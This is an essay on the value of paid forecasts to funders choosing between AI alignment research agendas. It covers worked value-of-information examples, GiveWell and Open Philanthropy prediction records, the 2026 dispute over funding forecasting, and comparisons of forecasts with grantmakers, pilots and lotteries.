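The people who judge the results should have no stake in them. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market in which two people who help to determine the outcome can also trade, and finds that they may collude and split the profit. Even judges who don't bet may think better of an agenda because it was popular, so the funder should avoid showing them the forecasts. Impartial judges can make the verdicts fairer, but they can't remove the effect of funding on the results. In the two-agenda example, they would correctly find that agendas in A's position succeed five times as often as those in B's.

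## What a forecast is worth to a funder

A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change the grant. A funder that will back AI control regardless gains nothing from even a perfect forecast. The value of information is how much a forecast, or any other evidence, improves the expected result of a decision. A forecast's value depends on how accurate it is, what the funder already believes and whether the funder can split its money between agendas.

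### Choosing between two agendas

Suppose a funder can back one of two agendas. One would yield 10 units of value if funded and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing at random yields 5 units on average. A forecast that picks the good agenda 73% of the time raises this to 7.3, so it is worth 2.3 units. A forecast that is right 55% of the time is worth only 0.5 units.

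The 73% accuracy figure comes from markets on whether published social science findings would replicate. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts about alignment agendas are, and a funder might never find out. If the forecasts were right 55% of the time, a funder would need nearly 800 settled questions to tell them from guesses, compared with about 35 if they were right 73% of the time.

A funder who already has a view gains less. Suppose it is 80% sure that Agenda A is the good one, and a forecast with 73% accuracy picks B. The chance that A is the good one is still

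(0.8 × 0.27) / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73) ≈ 60%

so the funder should back A anyway. Since neither answer would change the grant, the forecast is worthless for this decision.

Dividing the budget can also reduce the value of a forecast, because an agenda's first researchers often add more than its last ones. If half the money achieved exactly half as much, an even split would yield 5 units for certain, and the forecast would be worth as much as before. Suppose instead that the good agenda yields 10√*s* units when it gets a share *s* of the budget. An even split then yields 7.07 units without any forecast. With a forecast, the best plan is to give the agenda forecast to be better 88% of the money if the forecast is right 73% of the time, and 60% if it is right 55% of the time.

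| | All the money to one agenda | Best division of the money |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Forecast right 55% of the time | 5.50 | 7.11 |
| Forecast right 73% of the time | 7.30 | 7.78 |

The better forecast is now worth 0.7 units instead of 2.3, and the weaker one is worth almost nothing.

### The price of a forecast

In early 2025, the US government began cutting foreign aid, and GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, wanted to know how large the cuts would be. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $144,000 for superforecasters' answers to six questions, or $24,000 per question, according to GiveWell (2025). Open Philanthropy also gave Good Judgment $231,000 for a forecasting review on power-seeking AI.

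Whether a forecast is worth $24,000 depends on the size of the grant. Suppose the good agenda would return twice the grant and the other would return nothing, so choosing blindly breaks even on average. If all the money must go to one agenda, a forecast that is right 73% of the time is worth its price for grants above about $52,000, and one that is right 55% of the time is worth it for grants above $240,000. If the funder can divide the money as in the table, these thresholds rise to about $170,000 and $3.4 million.

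GiveWell also asked outside experts, and their average forecast was the same as the superforecasters', that US spending on global health in 2026 would be 52% of its 2024 level. GiveWell's own staff forecast 36%. On several narrower questions, the paid forecasts differed from the experts'. For example, superforecasters expected the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to raise 83% of what it had requested, while the experts expected 59%.

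GiveWell put little weight on any particular number, and concluded mainly that large cuts were plausible and hard to predict. It made nearly $50 million in grants in response to the cuts, according to its *Taking Lessons from a Year of Aid Cuts into 2026*. The forecasts cost about 0.3% of that, so even a slight improvement in the grants would have justified the price, but it isn't clear that the forecasts changed any of them.

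### How well funders predict their own grants

Some funders ask their staff to make predictions about each grant and check them later. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed 2,850 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff, who had scored 743 of them as true or false. A typical prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by a certain date.

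The staff were well calibrated overall. Events they considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Their Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They were weaker at telling likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 on a measure that runs from 0 to 0.25, where higher is better. Perfect calibration would have improved their Brier score only to about 0.213. Prieto reports that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and doubts whether greater accuracy would be worth the extra time.

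Even this modest score may overstate the staff's accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Staff also had some control over the outcomes. For example, one prediction gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, possibly because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Only 13% of the predictions had horizons of four years or more, as tailcalled's questions about alignment agendas did.

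GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examines 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 that its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Unlikely events happened slightly more often than the researchers expected and likely events slightly less often. For example, events that the researchers gave a 10% to 20% chance had an average forecast of 17% and happened 25% of the time. The researchers and their grantees were often too optimistic about how long work would take.

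GiveWell had trouble resolving some of its own forecasting questions. In January 2022 it forecast a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. An alignment funder that promises to judge an agenda in four years could easily find that it, too, has too little new data to do so.

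Neither record shows whether the funder chose the best grants, because the predictions cover only grants it made and many are about milestones such as hiring. Both show that recording and scoring predictions takes little effort. An alignment funder that did this for every grant would soon learn how accurate its staff's predictions were. It needs to know this before it can tell whether an outside forecast would improve on their judgement.

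### The dispute over funding forecasting

Philanthropists have funded forecasting platforms, tournaments and research, as well as particular forecasts. In April 2026, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argued against this spending in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (mabramov, 2026). The post estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. A comment below it puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000, so the same money could have saved about 20,000 children.

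mabramov's main complaint is that hardly anyone can name an important decision that improved because of a forecast. If forecasts were so useful, the argument goes, funders would be spending most of the money on teams of forecasters and on subsidies for important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and tools. On this view, forecasting has survived because it is a fun game that lets people feel productive.

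Ben, a Manifold user, compares forecasting sites to Wikipedia in his reply, *Forecasting is not overrated and it's probably funded appropriately*, because Wikipedia's benefits are also large but spread thinly over many readers. He puts Coefficient Giving's spending at about $50 million over nearly a decade, or roughly $5 million a year (he mistakenly writes $10 million). But he agrees that tens of millions more would probably not bring a great return, so the two posts differ more on past grants than on future ones.

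In the discussion of mabramov's post, Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, answered the demand for examples by saying that forecasts from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected AI systems to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects.

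This is the closest known case of a forecast changing AI research funding. The forecasts were only one influence, and the account comes from the organisation that produced them, although Rosenberg says that Coefficient Giving's public write-up cites the tournament. The forecasts affected what kind of work the funder asked for, not how it chose between rival agendas. There seems to be no public example of a forecast moving a grant from one alignment agenda to another.

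Rosenberg said that much of the institute's influence on AI companies and governments was confidential. mabramov offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to hear about it, and warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting tend to overrate it. Rosenberg himself was unsure whether forecasting research would have enough impact, and was disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

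His case for the future rests partly on AI, which he expects to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and to let decision-makers add confidential documents. Some decision-makers have told him that adding these documents is especially important. He also finds leaders in AI unusually willing to use forecasts, because they like numbers and face great uncertainty. mabramov replied that people in almost any field could claim that AI will transform it. If AI systems will soon forecast well without help, donors may even have a reason to wait.

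For a funder choosing between agendas, the price of a forecast matters more than the future of the field. FutureSearch's AI forecasts cost about $3 per proposal, so most of the expense is now the grantmaker's time. If that time is worth $100 an hour, buying a forecast and spending an hour reading it costs $103, which even a small chance of improving a large grant would justify. Another participant in the discussion noted that forecasters are rarely asked whether a research direction will work, because such questions are too narrow and poorly paid to attract the best forecasters. AI systems don't have that problem, but they may lack the inside knowledge needed to answer.

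Coefficient Giving had begun to close its Forecasting Fund before mabramov's post appeared. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it stopped accepting proposals for AI forecasting tools on 7 February 2026 and announced on 25 February that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer of those proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants through other programmes, including its main one on advanced AI. Forecasting projects may now have to compete more directly for funding with the alignment research they are supposed to help choose.

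### Forecasts that nobody uses

An accurate forecast has no effect if the person making the decision ignores it. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the executive director of the Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts, describes asking dozens of British policy officials about large forecasting reports. Most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to ask about, and advice to a minister that contained a bare percentage was likely to be sent back as too technical.

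The director also reports that effective altruist organisations, which champion forecasting, often neglect it in their own grantmaking. The director has a stake in this criticism, since the Swift Centre sells workshops as an alternative and had to fight for funding while platforms received millions. But a funder could easily test the director's advice, which is to have colleagues write down their probabilities and then discuss the largest differences. This may be more useful than a slightly more accurate average, because a gap of 40 points between two grantmakers shows them where more evidence could change the grant.

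*Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* attributes more of the problem to the forecasts. Its author, an experienced forecaster, had seen organisations that wanted to use forecasts but didn't get good ones. In a tournament on AI progress run by Open Philanthropy and Metaculus, each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and most of the skill seemed to lie in extending trends. The post recommends that organisations plan in advance how they will use a forecast in the decision.

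A forecast is worth more to a funder that is more likely to follow it. In the two-agenda example, the better forecast is worth 2.3 units to a funder that always follows it, but only 0.46 to one with a one-in-five chance of following it. Before paying, a grantmaker could write down which answers would lead to a larger grant, a smaller one or none. If every answer would lead to the same grant, the grantmaker has no reason to buy the forecast.

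An older objection is that forecasting draws researchers away from solving problems. Forecasters mostly weigh existing arguments, and even a perfect prediction of which agendas will fail doesn't help any agenda succeed. Prizes and leaderboards can add to the distraction. In the discussion of *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, one forecaster admits they were somewhat addicted to Metaculus and then to Manifold, and doubts that such sites are worth the time people spend on them.

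How much of researchers' time a forecast takes depends on the method. If ten alignment researchers each spent five hours on each of twenty agendas, they would use 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. The forecasts would be worth that time if they improved the work of hundreds of people even slightly, but not if the funder had already decided what to fund. A permanent contest with a public ranking could take far more time, much of it spent on questions that no funder needs answered.

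### A grantmaker, a pilot or a lottery

A forecast has to improve on what the funder would do without it, which is usually to trust an experienced grantmaker. If the grantmaker would pick the good agenda 65% of the time, a forecast that is right 73% of the time adds 0.8 units, compared with the 2.3 it would add over a random choice. If the grantmaker were right 75% of the time, she should overrule the forecast whenever they disagreed, so it could help only when she was less confident than usual.

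Experienced grantmakers can still be badly wrong. In 2020 GiveWell funded New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria small sums to bring children for vaccinations. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) reports that the programme was about twice as cost-effective as predicted, reaching roughly twice as many children as expected at about half the cost per child. An alignment grantmaker who was wrong by a factor of two might never know, because they may not have an outcome as easy to count as children reached.

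A funder can also buy evidence by paying for some of the research. Suppose a pilot of each agenda takes 5% of the budget, and the two pilots together identify the good agenda 80% of the time. If value rises in proportion to funding, the pilot of the good agenda yields 0.5 units and the rest of the budget yields 9 if it goes to the right place, so the expected total is

0.5 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.7

The table compares this with the other options when the main grant must go to one agenda. All the accuracy rates are assumptions.

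| Method | Expected yield |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 5.0 |
| Forecast right 55% of the time | 5.5 |
| Grantmaker right 65% of the time | 6.5 |
| Forecast right 73% of the time | 7.3 |
| Two pilots, right 80% of the time | 7.7 |

The pilots would have to be correct about 76% of the time to match the better forecast. That is more plausible for AI control than for natural abstractions, where a few months of work might reveal very little. Pilots also take time, and the better forecast would be worth more if the wait reduced the total value by more than about 5%. Some funders already offer small first grants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund for early-stage projects that started with about $1 million.

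A lottery does worst in the table because one of the two agendas is worthless. It does much better on a shortlist of good proposals. If one agenda would yield 10 units and the other 9, a random draw yields 9.5 on average, and following a forecast that is right 73% of the time raises that by only 0.23. A grantmaker who has ruled out the weak proposals and can't tell which of the rest is best could reasonably draw lots and spend the time on the next decision.
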